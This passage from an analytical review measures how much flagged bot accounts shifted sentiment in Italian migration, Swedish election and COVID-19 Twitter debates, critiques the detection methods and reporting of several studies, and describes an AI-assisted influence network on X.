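| Positive, other accounts | 49.62% | 50.50% | 63.24% |
| Composition effect, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.02 |

In the migration data, flagged accounts changed the share of positive tweets by 0.0112 / 0.9888 × (47.97 − 49.60), or about −0.02 percentage points, so removing them all would have raised the share by that amount. Removing them would have lowered the share by 0.08 points in the COVID-19 data and by 0.02 points in the general traffic.

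These effects are small even when counted in tweets. Flagged accounts sent about 1,978 positive tweets about migration. If they had been as positive as other accounts, they would have sent about 2,046. The difference is 68 tweets out of 367,367. Flagged accounts could produce the whole gap by retweeting one negative message about 137 times.

The migration gap of 1.6 points may also be due to chance. In a random sample of 4,124 independent tweets, the percentage of positive ones would typically vary by up to 1.5 points either way. Retweets of the same message are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

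Chance is a less likely explanation for the 3.5-point gap in the COVID-19 data because that dataset has many more tweets. But the gap amounts to only about 1,690 tweets from flagged accounts. If those accounts posted case numbers more often than people did, and Polyglot scored *positivo* as a positive word, scoring errors could account for the whole gap.

The topic affected the share of positive messages far more than the flagged accounts did. Migration tweets were 13.7 points less positive than general traffic, a difference roughly 700 times the composition effect. Some of that difference may come from the search terms, since a tweet about a shipwreck is likely to contain other negative words.

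### The most that the flagged accounts could have done

If every migration tweet from a flagged account had been negative, P_bot would have been zero and the composition effect would have been 0.0112 × (0 − 49.62), or about −0.6 points. If every one had been positive, the effect would have been about +0.6 points. The same calculation for COVID-19 gives a limit of about 1.2 points in either direction.

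Better sentiment software would not change the bots' estimated effect by much. Suppose Polyglot labels 80% of truly positive tweets as positive, but also 20% of truly negative ones. If these error rates are the same for bots and other accounts, the measured gap between their shares of positive tweets is 80% − 20%, or 60%, of the true gap. Correcting for this would increase the migration effect from about 0.02 to 0.03 points. However bad the software is, the true gap can't exceed 100 points, so the effect can't exceed the bots' share of the tweets, here 1.12 points.

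The same limit applies to stance. If people's tweets were split evenly for and against closing the ports, and every tweet from a flagged account supported closing them, the share in favour would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. But this estimate covers only tweets that Polyglot gave a clear tone. A slogan such as "Close the ports" has an obvious stance but may contain none of the words Polyglot lists, and it would then be left out of the sample.

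The limit on how far bots can move the share is low because flagged accounts sent so few of the tweets with a clear tone. In the migration debate, they made up 7.4% of accounts but sent only 1.1% of these tweets, an average of 0.4 each, compared with 3.1 for other accounts. The published figures don't show whether they tweeted little or mostly in a neutral tone. Such low counts are roughly what one would expect from a detector trained on bought followers, whereas busy propaganda bots would tweet more.

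### What larger numbers of bots would do

Other studies have reported much larger shares of bot messages. The review *COVID-19 Misinformation Online and Health Literacy* repeats an estimate by the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler that bots circulated 42% of 112 million social media posts about the virus. Botswatch put the share at 28% in the German debate on the migration pact, but that figure can't be checked.

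The table shows how many points bots would take off the overall share of positive messages if exactly half of people's messages were positive.

| Bots' share of messages | 48% of bots' messages positive | 40% positive | None positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 28% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| 42% | 0.8 | 4.2 | 21.0 |

In the first column, where the gap in tone is about as small as in the Italian migration data, even bots that send 42% of the messages shift the overall share of positive messages by less than a point. The gap for COVID-19 was larger, at 3.5 points, but bots sending 42% of the messages would still shift the overall share by only about 1.5 points. Readers can therefore learn little about tone from headlines about the number of bots unless the measured gap is also given.

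When people's messages are evenly split between positive and negative, bots have to send at least 2% of all messages to move the positive share by one percentage point, and 2% is enough only if all the b

messages have the same tone. An operator with a limited number of accounts would therefore shift the share more by posting consistently angry messages than by imitating the mix of moods in ordinary conversation, but the consistent tone would also make the accounts easier to spot.

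### Missed bots and different detectors

The three Italian datasets don't show whether bots were more active in one debate than in another, because Aletti's team used two different detectors. The migration labels come from the decision tree trained on bought followers, and the COVID-19 and general traffic labels from an algorithm by Botometer's makers. The flagged share of tweets was twice as high for COVID-19 as for migration, but the change of detector could explain the difference. If that algorithm used Botometer's sentiment features, the labelling itself would also produce part of the COVID-19 gap in tone.

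The composition effect also depends on how many bots the detector missed. Missed bots count as people, so their tweets are included in the percentage for other accounts. Suppose bots sent 11.2% of the tweets about migration and the decision tree caught only a tenth of those. If the missed tweets had the same tone as the ones it caught, the true composition effect would be about −0.2 percentage points. If every missed tweet was negative, 55.3% of people's tweets would have been positive, and bots would have lowered the overall positive share by 5.7 points.

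The second case is extreme, but even a milder one would require detection to have missed many bots. If 40% of bots' tweets were positive, bots would have had to send 9.4% of the migration tweets to lower the overall positive share by one percentage point. That is more than eight times the share that flagged accounts sent.

False positives make the effect of the flagged bots smaller. If two-thirds of the tweets from flagged accounts came from people, the flagged bots would have sent less than 0.4% of the total and could have moved the share of positive messages by only about 0.2 percentage points.

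Researchers could narrow this range by drawing a random sample of tweets and checking by hand who sent them. Sampling tweets would work better than sampling accounts, because an account that tweets 1,000 times affects the total far more than one that tweets once. If they checked who sent 500 tweets and found no bots, the composition effect in an evenly divided debate would probably be less than about 0.3 points.

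### Limits of a monthly average

The formula treats people's messages as fixed, so it misses any effect bots have on what people write. If a bot's angry tweet provokes ten people into angry replies, those replies count as human messages, and the share of positive messages falls among people as well as overall.

The share of positive tweets can also stay the same while a debate becomes harsher. Suppose bots add 500 tweets praising a minister and 500 insulting him to an evenly divided debate. The share stays at 50%, but there are now 1,000 more strongly worded tweets. Readers might well notice the difference if the debate had been mostly neutral news reports, but a measure that drops neutral tweets would not show it.

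Monthly averages can also hide short bursts. Over the 31 days of migration data, other accounts sent an average of about 11,700 clear-toned tweets a day. If flagged accounts had sent all 4,124 of theirs on one day, they would have supplied 26% of that day's total. If those tweets had all been negative, they could have lowered the share of positive tweets by about 13 points that day, but by only 0.6 points over the month.

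## What studies of migration debates found

Flagged accounts barely changed the share of positive tweets in the Italian migration debate, but even a few accounts can help particular politicians by retweeting them repeatedly. Caldarelli and colleagues, who collected the tweets, studied whose messages the flagged accounts were spreading and did not score the tweets' tone. Other researchers have looked for bots in Germany's debate on the UN migration pact, the American dispute over a migrant caravan and Sweden's 2018 election. Only some published enough for readers to check their results.

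### Three camps in the Italian debate

The tweets date from a month of argument about a rescue at sea. In August 2018 the Italian coastguard ship *Diciotti* had picked up almost 200 people off Lampedusa, and the government kept them from landing for ten days. Judges wanted to prosecute the interior minister, Matteo Salvini, for kidnapping, but the Senate blocked the prosecution on 19 February 2019. The search terms suited this dispute, since they included *ong* (NGO), *seawatch* (a charity that runs rescue ships) and *guardia costiera libica* (Libyan coast guard), as well as words for migrants and shipwrecks.

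To find the political camps, Caldarelli's team started by linking pairs of verified accounts that shared more retweeters than their popularity would explain. It then used a program to find groups with many links inside them and few between them, without setting the number of groups in advance.

Three large groups emerged. The first contained the governing parties and the right, including Salvini, the opposition leader Giorgia Meloni and the Five Star Movement. The second formed around the centre-left Democratic Party. The third included charities, newspapers, politicians to the left of the Democratic Party, and several film directors and singers. The same method had separated Five Star from the right in an earlier study of the 2018 election campaign, but their supporters were indistinguishable in the migration debate.

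The team then assigned everyone else to a camp by the accounts they retweeted. For each user it calculated

polarization = links to the user's main group / all the user's links to verified accounts.

A user with 20 links, 19 of them to the Democratic Party's group, scores 0.95. Most scores were close to 1, so few people retweeted across camps. But about half of the ordinary users had no link to any verified account, so the team had to guess their camp from the other ordinary users they retweeted. After ten rounds of this, more than 40% of all accounts and more than half of flagged accounts still had no camp. The high share among flagged accounts makes it doubtful that most of them were political bots.

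### Separating regular retweeting from chance

Someone who retweets hundreds of messages a month will sometimes retweet Salvini twice just because he posts so much. To set such cases aside, the team used a null model, which describes what the data would look like if nothing mattered except how active each account was and how popular each tweet was. The procedure has four steps:

1. Count each account's original tweets, each account's retweets, and how often users retweeted each message.
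2. Consider all the random debates that would have the same totals on average.
3. For each author and each retweeter, work out how many of the author's tweets the retweeter would share in those random debates.
4. Link the two only if the real number is too high for chance.

If the author's tweets are about as popular as everyone else's, the expected number is roughly

author's tweets × retweeter's retweets / all original tweets.

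Suppose a debate has 500,000 original tweets, 200 of them by one author. A user who made 500 retweets at random would retweet that author 0.2 times on average. The probability of three or more such retweets is about 1 in 900, but the team tested more than a billion pairs, so coincidences that rare could occur a million times. The team therefore kept only links whose probability of arising by chance was below about 3 in 10 million, which in this example requires at least six retweets.

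The filter left 14,883 accounts and 34,302 links. The share of flagged accounts fell from about 7% to about 2.5%, or some 370 accounts, because only about 4% of them passed the filter, compared with 12% of the others. Caldarelli and colleagues conclude that the number of bots with a significant effect on the discussion "is limited". The flagged accounts that remained were much more political than the rest, as only about 5% of them belonged to no political camp.

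### The bot squads

The team next ranked authors by a hub score, using a method designed for ranking web pages. An author scores highly if the accounts that regularly retweet it also retweet other high-scoring authors. The top 20 authors all belonged to the camp of the government and the right. The table shows the top six.

| Hub | Regular retweeters | Flagged among them | Compared with the average |
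|---|---|---|---|
| Matteo Salvini | 3,473 | 2.3% | 1.06 times |
| Journalist at a site backed by a neo-fascist party | 1,270 | 0.3% | 0.14 times |
| Another journalist at the same site | 1,199 | 0.4% | 0.19 times |
| Giorgia Meloni | 1,303 | 3.2% | 1.44 times |
| Journalist at *Il Fatto Quotidiano* | 1,040 | 0.5% | 0.22 times |
| Unverified user with similar views | 809 | 1.1% | 0.50 times |

Hub scores favor accounts in the largest closely connected group rather than those with the largest audiences, so the top-ranked accounts tend to come from a single camp. One charity that helps migrants had 1,104 regular retweeters, more than six of the top ten hubs had, but it ranked 452nd because its retweeters had few connections to the right-wing accounts at the top.

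According to the study's abstract, the strongest hubs had more bots than expected among their followers, meaning the accounts that regularly retweeted them. Among the top 20 hubs, this was true only of Salvini and Meloni, and five had no retweeters flagged as bots. Salvini had about 80 flagged retweeters, compared with about 76 for an average account with as many retweeters, and a difference of four could easily be chance. Meloni had about 42, compared with an expected 29. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, but among 20 accounts some would stand out by luck.

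Twenty-two flagged accounts each regularly retweeted more than one member of a group of 22 unflagged accounts. The team called these flagged accounts a bot squad, which gave the study its name. Another 128 flagged accounts retweeted only one member of the group. Nine of the 22 unflagged accounts were among the top ten hubs, and nearly all belonged to the government and right-wing camp. A smaller squad formed around newspapers and broadcasters, but no two of those outlets' accounts shared more than two bots.

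This is good evidence of selective amplification, because the flagged accounts in the squad retweeted the same few authors far more often than a random retweeter would. It's weaker evidence of a coordinated operation, because plenty of people who like Salvini also like Meloni. The main analysis doesn't compare the squad with unflagged accounts. If the two politicians shared just as many of their unflagged retweeters, the squad would look like any other group of supporters. Some members of the squad may also be devoted supporters whom the detector mistook for bots.

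The version of the study published in 2020 adds a better reason to think that software was involved. The right-wing squad mostly retweeted, but 89% of its original tweets contained a link, and 97% of those links led to one website, voxnews.info, which two Italian fact-checking sites had blacklisted for political disinformation. A program that posts the site's articles would produce exactly this pattern, although a person could also link to one site this consistently.

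Neither version establishes who ran the accounts. The 2019 version suggests that the hubs and their squads "join together" to raise the hubs' visibility, which implies that the politicians took part. In the 2020 version, the team says it can't make any claim about the strategy behind the squads. The data couldn't support such a claim, because anybody can set up a program to retweet a minister without the minister's involvement.

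The squad was also small compared with the same politicians' human support. Its 22 members made up at most 0.6% of Salvini's regular retweeters. They may have retweeted more than most, but the study doesn't measure how many more people saw his messages as a result, or whether any of those people changed their minds.

### Germany's debate on the UN migration pact

Much less is known about the bots that, according to Botswatch, sent 28% of tweets on the UN migration pact. Gallwitz (2020) writes in *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, a statement to a German parliamentary inquiry on artificial intelligence, that Botswatch never published its study. Readers therefore have no detector, threshold or list of accounts to examine, and no measure of tone.

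It isn't clear what the 28% is a percentage of. One team collected almost 70,000 tweets using the pact's most important hashtags, while the German collection that Jakob Guhl describes has 267,865. At 28%, bots would have sent about 20,000 tweets in the smaller collection or 75,000 in the larger one.

Gallwitz and Kreil note that Germany's Federal Council, which represents the states, had called in November 2018 for a law requiring labels on social bots, before Botswatch's claim became news in December. The claim gave supporters of the pact a convenient number, since it suggested that much of the opposition wasn't real.

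Some of the opposition certainly came from people. ISD (2018), a report on how the debate developed by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, describes a YouTube video of 7 September in which the writer Gerhard Wisnewski predicted that millions of migrants would come to Germany and that criticism of "unlimited migration" would be censored. A video like that can bring many viewers to Twitter within days, and a detector may misclassify them as bots. Gallwitz gives an example from Bolivia in 2019, where opponents of President Evo Morales shared instructions on Facebook for joining Twitter. Observers blamed bots for the resulting wave of new accounts. Many of the usernames ended in eight digits, which looked suspicious, but Twitter was adding those digits to most new accounts automatically.

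The 28% figure is therefore not evidence that bots took part in the German debate, though they may have.

### The migrant caravan

In autumn 2018, shortly before the US midterm elections, a caravan of several thousand Central American migrants was travelling north through Mexico. *An Insight Into How Bots Spread Propaganda Against the Migrant Caravan*, a data-journalism project, examined tweets about the caravan from accounts labelled as bots. Its researchers judged almost half of the tweets to be both harassing and politically divisive. They counted only about 3% as hate speech, but they used a narrow definition under which a racial slur or threatening language was not enough on its own.

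The accounts also responded to the news. When someone mailed bombs to prominent Democrats that October, the accounts posted about the bombs and the caravan together, as if the two were connected. A person could have written these messages and left a program to repeat them, so this doesn't require sophisticated software.

Other researchers examined influential bots in the wider American immigration debate before the same elections. The ten most influential all opposed immigration, relied on fear and other negative emotions, and posted their own messages as well as retweeting other bots. The researchers thought the retweets were meant to create a false impression of agreement.

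However, ten accounts picked for their influence are weak evidence about the rest, and the number of nasty tweets from bots needs to be compared with the number from people. The findings also depend on the accounts being bots, and checks on flagged accounts have often cast doubt on that.

### Sweden's 2018 election

Johan Fernquist and his colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency compared automated accounts with people. They collected 1,005,276 tweets from 70,973 accounts between March and September 2018 by searching for the Swedish word for "the election" and similar terms. The tweets therefore cover the campaign as a whole, in which immigration was a leading topic.

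Their detector was a random forest that used 140 features from profiles and tweets. The team trained it on about 1,600 bots and 3,600 people from three older datasets and tested it on the spam accounts from Rome's 2014 mayoral election. The most important features included the ratio of likes an account gave to accounts it followed, and the time between its retweets. The election analysis doesn't give a threshold or list the flagged accounts.

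Fernquist's team also used "bot" in an unusual sense, to mean any account that behaved automatically, whether or not software controlled it. *Fantastic bots and where to find them* (Svenaeus, 2020) explains that they did so because researchers can't see who is typing a tweet. This definition counts a person who retweets mechanically as a bot, so the study can't show how much of the activity was controlled by software.

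The detector flagged about 6% of accounts, which had sent 8% of the tweets. When the team assumed that every account Twitter had suspended was also a bot, an assumption it called "somewhat extreme", the shares rose to 12% of accounts and 9% of tweets.

The number of flagged accounts rose by 167% between July and August. The number of genuine accounts also rose, by 118%, because people take more interest in an election as it approaches. The ratio of flagged to genuine accounts therefore rose by a little over a fifth. Some of that increase could be false positives, if people who join Twitter for an election look more like bots than long-standing users do.

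The team sampled 547 tweets from flagged accounts and 516 from genuine ones, all from the week before or after the vote. At least two research assistants sorted each tweet by type, such as support for a party or criticism of one, without knowing which kind of account had sent it. The coding measures stance towards parties rather than tone, and because it was blind, it is more convincing than most work on the subject. The team found "only minor differences" in the types of message the two groups sent. With samples this size, gaps of up to about six percentage points could be due to chance.

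The groups differed more in which parties they supported. Flagged accounts were more likely than genuine ones to back the Sweden Democrats, who want less immigration, but also more likely to back the Left Party. Alternative for Sweden, a new anti-immigration party that won no seats, received about a quarter of the expressions of support in each group. Genuine accounts were therefore far more favourable to it than voters were. The newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* found that just 15 accounts had sent half of the 14,000 tweets carrying the party's hashtag. They averaged about 470 tweets each, which an enthusiast could send without automation.

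The Local's *Twitter bots amplify anti-immigration sentiment ahead of Swedish election* (2018) had used the agency's early figures to report that bots made up 6% of accounts and produced 12% of content, and that most of them were spreading nationalist and anti-immigration messages. In the later analysis, most of the flagged accounts were at the edges of the retweet network, among accounts that had neither retweeted anyone in the data nor been retweeted, rather than in the anti-immigration part. Flagged accounts did make up a larger share of the anti-immigration cluster than of the other political cluster, but the team found no large group of them devoted to one author, as it might have if someone had bought bots.

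*Swedish study notes surge in automated Twitter accounts* (Olsen, 2018) misstated a finding of the early study. The study found that support for the Sweden Democrats was 40% more common among bots than among genuine accounts, but the news report said that "40 percent of them are more likely to support" the party. If 20% of genuine accounts had supported the party, the original finding would mean that 28% of bots did. A reader of the news report could easily conclude that 40% of bots did.

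*Even in Sweden?* (Schroeder, 2020) discusses how bots supported the Sweden Democrats and points to anti-immigrant news websites that promoted the party's agenda. Those sites were among the ten most common links for flagged, genuine and suspended accounts, and made up half of the ten for suspended accounts. Suspended accounts also formed small clusters that retweeted a single author, mostly in the anti-immigration part of the network. This looks more like amplification than anything the detector found, although Twitter may have suspended some of these accounts for what they linked to rather than for automation.

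### An AI-driven network on X

The best-documented recent case also comes from Sweden. In August 2026, the country's Psychological Defence Agency described a network of about 1,200 accounts on X, partly run by AI, that it had named Holiday (MPF, 2026). The accounts had made more than 50,000 posts, comments and shares aimed at Sweden and several other countries. Immigration was one of their regular subjects, along with the economy and the climate.

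Staff at Sweden's central bank noticed the first accounts without a bot score, after an exercise in spotting influence campaigns. The Swedish accounts had AI-generated pictures, few followers and similar creation dates, and all had changed their usernames in spring 2025 and deleted their earlier activity.

The network would have been hard to detect with many of the methods used in earlier studies. Its accounts averaged only about 42 posts each, so a rule that flags accounts posting 50 tweets a day would probably have missed them. They were also more than ten years old, and an operator can evade a detector that relies on account age by buying old accounts.

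In spring 2025, some of the accounts strongly praised a political proposal while others attacked it. Each had consistent views and interests, and some posted about football or looking forward to the holidays, probably to seem human. The network went quiet late in the year. When it returned months later, it was larger, posted around the clock, used sarcasm and humour, and replied directly to real users. It followed whatever was trending and joined in attacks on politicians, companies and news organisations.

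Gallwitz argued in 2020 that bots like these were not technically feasible, because a chatbot then needed weeks of programming for each new topic, by which time the Twitter debate would be over. That was a reasonable objection to claims about the 2018 debates, but language models have since removed the need for that programming.

Posting on both sides makes the network's effect on sentiment hard to measure. MPF mapped one day of the network's posts in spring 2026, marking each as negative, positive or neutral. Roughly equal numbers of positive and negative posts would largely cancel out in the share of positive messages. MPF says that the later posts received more views and likes than the earlier ones, and drew replies from real Swedish users. It doesn't estimate the network's share of any debate or say whether the network changed anyone's opinion of immigration.

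The case also shows that automation and foreign control need separate evidence. MPF has evidence that a state ordered the network and clear signs that a company in East Asia built it, but it has made no definitive technical attribution. The company advertises on Telegram, sells ready-made groups of accounts and offers to run them for the customer. Its prices depend partly on how much local manual work a job needs, so people may do some of the posting even in a network sold as automated. A person abroad who poses as a Swedish voter is just as deceptive as a program, but even a perfect bot detector would classify that account as human.

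An account's apparent location is also a poor guide. The operators of the Holiday network falsified data to make every Swedish account in it seem to connect from Sweden. Tracing an account to the supplier would not identify the customer either. Some of the same accounts had earlier taken part in campaigns aimed at the United States, China and Taiwan, under other names and in other languages, and MPF thinks different customers probably ordered those campaigns. X closed all the accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour in summer 2026, after the Swedish authorities reported them. X's rule against such behaviour applies whether a person or a program does the posting.

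## What studies of COVID-19 debates found

In May 2020, the Atlanta public radio station WABE carried an NPR story in which Kathleen Carley's team at Carnegie Mellon attributed about 45% of coronavirus tweets to bot-like accounts. The study behind this figure was not yet public. According to a university news release, *CMU researchers show most Twitter accounts tweeting about the coronavirus are bots* (Simonton, 2020), bots made up 82% of the 50 most influential retweeters and 62% of the top 1,000.

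Readers could check almost none of this, because Carley had not yet published the study and neither story gives a threshold, an error rate or a list of accounts. The stories do describe some of the signs the team used to identify bots, including how often an account tweeted, how often others mentioned it, and whether it reported locations in several countries within a few hours. These signs make a person who retweets all day more likely to look like a bot, so the method probably raised the share of top retweeters counted as bots.

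Carley told NPR that the activity looked like "a propaganda machine" and matched Russian and Chinese methods, but that proving this would take enormous resources. She also told Simonton that some bots were retweeting the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Neither story reports a measure of tone. The later comparison by Ng and Carley included coronavirus tweets and flagged 21.9% of users, but that figure is an average over seven events, so it can't be used to confirm or refute the 45%.

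### Seven studies side by side

Seven other studies are more informative, and two of them focus on what bots wrote about. In *What Types of COVID-19 Conspiracies Are Populated by Twitter Bots?*, Ferrara (2020) looked for phrases typical of bot-like accounts in the first weeks of the pandemic. In *Social Bots’ Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022) counted frequent words and read examples.

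The other five studies measured tone or emotion. *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used tweets from three days that marked stages in the WHO's response. *A comparative study of Bot Detection techniques methods* (Antenore, Camacho-Rodríguez and Panizzi, 2021) built and compared several detectors, then applied one of them to five pandemic topics. *Assessing the Role of Social Bots During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez, 2022) covered three months of tweets from the first wave, and *Social Bots’ Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) covered a single week in January 2022. *Digital intermediaries in pandemic times* (Elayan and Sykora, 2024) looked for expressions of stress, fear and sadness.

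The table lists the studies by the date of their tweets. A dash marks a detail missing from the study's abstract.

| Study | Tweets | Dates | Detector and threshold | Accounts flagged | Measure of tone | Flagged accounts compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara | 43.3 million | 21 January to 12 March 2020 | Botometer, top tenth against bottom tenth of scores | 10% by design | None | More conspiracy phrases |
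| Shi and colleagues | 195,201 | 22 and 31 January, 11 March 2020 | Botometer, 0.5 | 9.2% | LIWC | More negative on some topics, more positive on others |
| Elayan and Sykora | 5.6 million | Two months early in the pandemic | – | Over 15% of active users | Stress, fear and sadness | Retweeted more stress and fear |
| Antenore and colleagues | 27,000 to 414,000 per topic | January to May 2020 | Their own, using profiles | 7% to 18% | VADER and hashtags | More negative on Trump, less negative on lockdown, similar on three topics |
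| Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez | 10.1 million | 16 March to 15 June 2020 | Botometer, 0.8 | 8.4% | VADER | Very slightly more negative |
| Zhang and colleagues (vaccines) | 255,277 | 11 December 2020 to 31 August 2021 | Botometer, 0.5 | 8.9% | None | More optimistic, judging by examples |
| Zhang and colleagues (one week) | 54,919 | 16 to 22 January 2022 | Botometer, 0.5 | 22% | TextBlob | Nearly the same |

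LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) measures the percentage of words that fall into categories such as positive emotion or anger. TextBlob, like VADER, calculates a score between −1 and 1 from preset values for individual words.

In these studies, flagged accounts sent well under 45% of the tweets over a whole debate: about 9.5% in Shi's data, 11% in the vaccine data, 21% in the spring of 2020 and 26% in January 2022. They sent more than 45% only in the smallest of Antenore's five topics.

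### Most of the gaps in tone are tiny

Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez report in their abstract that normal users scored positively and bots negatively. The averages were 0.011 for normal users and −0.016 for bots, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both are neutral by the standard in VADER's documentation, which recommends treating any text between −0.05 and 0.05 as neutral. Tweets within each group varied about 16 times as much as the two averages differed. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random tweet from a bot would be more negative than a random tweet from a normal user about 52% of the time.

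The difference is statistically significant, but with millions of tweets nearly any difference would be. If the published averages are averages over tweets, the flagged accounts lowered the overall average by about 0.003. Detection errors could make the measured gap smaller than the true one. If only a third of the flagged accounts were bots and the rest were typical users, the true gap would be about 0.08 instead of 0.026, which is still small on a scale two points wide.

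The results from Shi and colleagues differ by topic. The team used a program to sort the tweets into topics by the words that tend to occur together, then subtracted the percentage of negative words from the percentage of positive ones. The table gives the results for six of the eleven topics the team named.

| Topic | Flagged accounts | Other accounts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the US | −2.22 | −2.15 | −0.07 |
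| Health risks | −1.79 | −1.84 | +0.05 |
| COVID-19 in China | −0.95 | −0.69 | −0.26 |
| Economic impacts | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.24 |
| Disease prevention | +1.47 | +0.90 | +0.57 |
| Impacts on public life | +1.87 | +0.24 | +1.63 |

Flagged accounts were more negative on seven of the eleven topics and more positive on four. The gap for the United States, a prominent topic in the paper's conclusions, amounts to one extra negative word in about 1,400, or roughly one in every 48 tweets of 30 words. By far the largest gap is on public life, where flagged accounts were more positive. Shi's tables don't show how much the scores varied, so a reader can't tell which gaps are larger than chance would produce.

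Shi and colleagues report that flagged accounts expressed more anxiety than people on all four negative topics. But the human anxiety figures appear to be a copying error, because they are identical to the human sadness figures on all four topics (0.78, 0.78, 0.46 and 0.58). The flagged accounts' figures are also doubtful. On the American topic, their sadness, anger and anxiety add up to 4.5% of words, although negative words of every kind make up only 3.6%. The anxiety finding is therefore too unreliable to use.

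### News feeds counted as bots

Many of the flagged accounts were passing on news. In January 2022, Zhang and colleagues found that these accounts tweeted mainly about case numbers, deaths and vaccine research, while other users wrote about daily life, travel and jobs. Their profiles often contained the words "news", "world" and "politics", and many used an organisation's logo as their profile picture. The team concluded that the bots were posing as news publishers to manipulate opinion, but a simpler explanation is that many were news publishers that post their headlines automatically.

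The follower numbers fit this explanation but have their own problems. Flagged accounts had 629,052 followers on average, 166 times as many as the others. That average implies a total of more than six billion followers for the 10,098 flagged accounts, which is hard to reconcile with a chart in which only one account has more than ten million. The average may count a few very large accounts more than once because they tweeted many times.

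Counting news feeds as bots pulls the bots' average tone towards neutral. Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez separated "self-declared" bots, which resemble accounts that openly identify themselves as automated, from other bots. The busiest self-declared bots posted official case numbers or belonged to digital magazines and news agencies. The self-declared group's average sentiment score was 0.008, close to that of normal users, while the other bots averaged −0.016. Combining the two groups gives an average of −0.004, which shrinks the gap between bots and normal users by nearly half.

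Not all the accounts left after excluding news feeds spread propaganda. Many of the undeclared bots described themselves as technology companies or as political, environmental or military activists. An angry activist misclassified as a bot by Botometer would also fall into this group, and when researchers earlier checked flagged accounts in COVID-19 debates by hand, almost all were people or ordinary organisations.

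### The tweets about Trump

Antenore and colleagues found the only large gap in tone. Among tweets about Donald Trump and the virus from 4 to 21 February 2020, VADER classed almost 80% of those from flagged accounts as negative, compared with 42% of the others. Flagged accounts sent 56% of the tweets, so the composition effect is 0.56 × 38, or about 21 percentage points, compared with hundredths of a point in the Italian data.

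However, the topic was small. About 1,850 flagged accounts sent some 15,000 tweets, an average of eight each, while the other 8,300 accounts sent fewer than 12,000. The flagged accounts sent about 5,700 more negative tweets than people would have sent at their own rate. These extra tweets made up only about 0.8% of the total across all five of Antenore's topics. Someone who followed that conversation would have seen much more negativity, but the pandemic debate as a whole hardly changed.

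These accounts may not have been attacking Trump. Antenore's team also measured stance by sorting the hashtags by hand, marking slogans such as #Trump2020 as positive, and insults to Trump or support for the Democrats as negative. The result was very different. Almost 85% of the flagged accounts' tweets took no side, compared with fewer than half of the other accounts' tweets. Popular hashtags among the flagged accounts included #virus, #flu, #tiktok and the name of an airline whose plane had just crashed in Turkey. A program that posts headlines about disease and accidents would get negative scores from VADER without expressing any opinion of the president. The hashtag results therefore suggest that the accounts were news feeds, although Antenore and colleagues describe them as bots spreading discontent with Trump's policies.

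In the tweets about lockdown, tone and stance also differed, this time among people. The tweets date from 10 May 2020, when the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced the first steps out of lockdown. Just over half of the tweets from unflagged accounts were negative in tone, while tweets from flagged accounts were about evenly divided between positive, neutral and negative. Judged by hashtag, though, 12.7% of the unflagged accounts' tweets supported lockdown and protective measures, and only 6.4% opposed them. A negative tweet could come from someone angry that the restrictions were ending. The flagged accounts, at about 12% of the total, made this debate roughly two percentage points less negative.

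On the remaining topics, Wuhan and the outbreak in January and the pandemic in late March, the two groups had much the same tone. That could be because bots sounded like people or because the detector was mostly flagging people. Antenore's team chose this detector because it needs only a profile and can keep up with a live stream of tweets. In tests on two collections of accounts that other researchers had labelled by hand, it found only 17% and 13% of the bots, and wrongly flagged 6% and 7% of the people. It flagged about 7% of accounts in the two January topics, so nearly all of those could be false positives. That error rate would not explain the 18% flagged in the Trump topic, unless the detector wrongly flags more of the people who tweet about politics.

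### Conspiracy phrases and hashtags

Ferrara compared the 10% of accounts with the highest Botometer scores to the 10% with the lowest. This avoided choosing a threshold and left out the doubtful cases in the middle. He then listed the hashtags and three-word phrases that were among the ten most common in one group but not in the other.

Accounts with low bot scores wrote mostly about public health. Among the high-scoring accounts, Ferrara found one group that posted news and another that promoted QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret plot against Trump, and Infowars, a conspiracy website. The conspiracy phrases peaked within days of one another in mid-February 2020. When he read the tweets, he found hundreds that followed a template: a reference to coronavirus news, a string of hashtags and a link, usually to a YouTube video. Some accounts had sent thousands of tweets like this, which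 is decent evidence of automation and better than a bot score alone.

Ferrara's study doesn't show how many of the high-scoring accounts were bots, and two of his checks are weaker than he suggests. One is the strong correlation he reports between high bot scores and suspension by Twitter. His table shows that Twitter had suspended 2.2% of accounts in the highest-scoring twentieth and 2.3% in the lowest-scoring twentieth. The suspension rate was highest, at about 3.5%, among accounts in between.

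He also writes that low-scoring accounts in the phrase analysis were 414 times as likely to have a verified badge as high-scoring ones. The correct figure is about 41 times, because nine of the 1,803 high-scoring accounts had a badge, which is 0.5% and not the 0.05% he gives. Most people didn't have a badge either, so lacking one is weak evidence that a program runs an account.

A more serious worry is that many of the high-scoring accounts were new or had tweeted little, and Botometer tends to give such accounts high scores whoever runs them. The 5% of accounts with the highest scores had posted about 1,600 tweets on average, compared with 15,000 for the 5% with the lowest. Ferrara writes that high-scoring accounts were on average less than 100 days old when they first tweeted about the virus, but his table puts the average at more than three years. If the lower figure is right, some of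 these accounts may have belonged to people who joined Twitter because of the pandemic.

Ferrara didn't measure tone, which can't be inferred from a conspiracy hashtag alone. A tweet celebrating the "Great Awakening", a QAnon slogan, would probably score as positive. *Unraveling the Use of Disinformation Hashtags by Social Bots* (2025) continues this line of research by treating the hashtags as a network. This kind of analysis can show which subjects bots connect, such as the virus and 5G, but it may not distinguish accounts that believe the 5G rumour from those that debunk it, since both can use #5G.

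### Thresholds, dates and word lists

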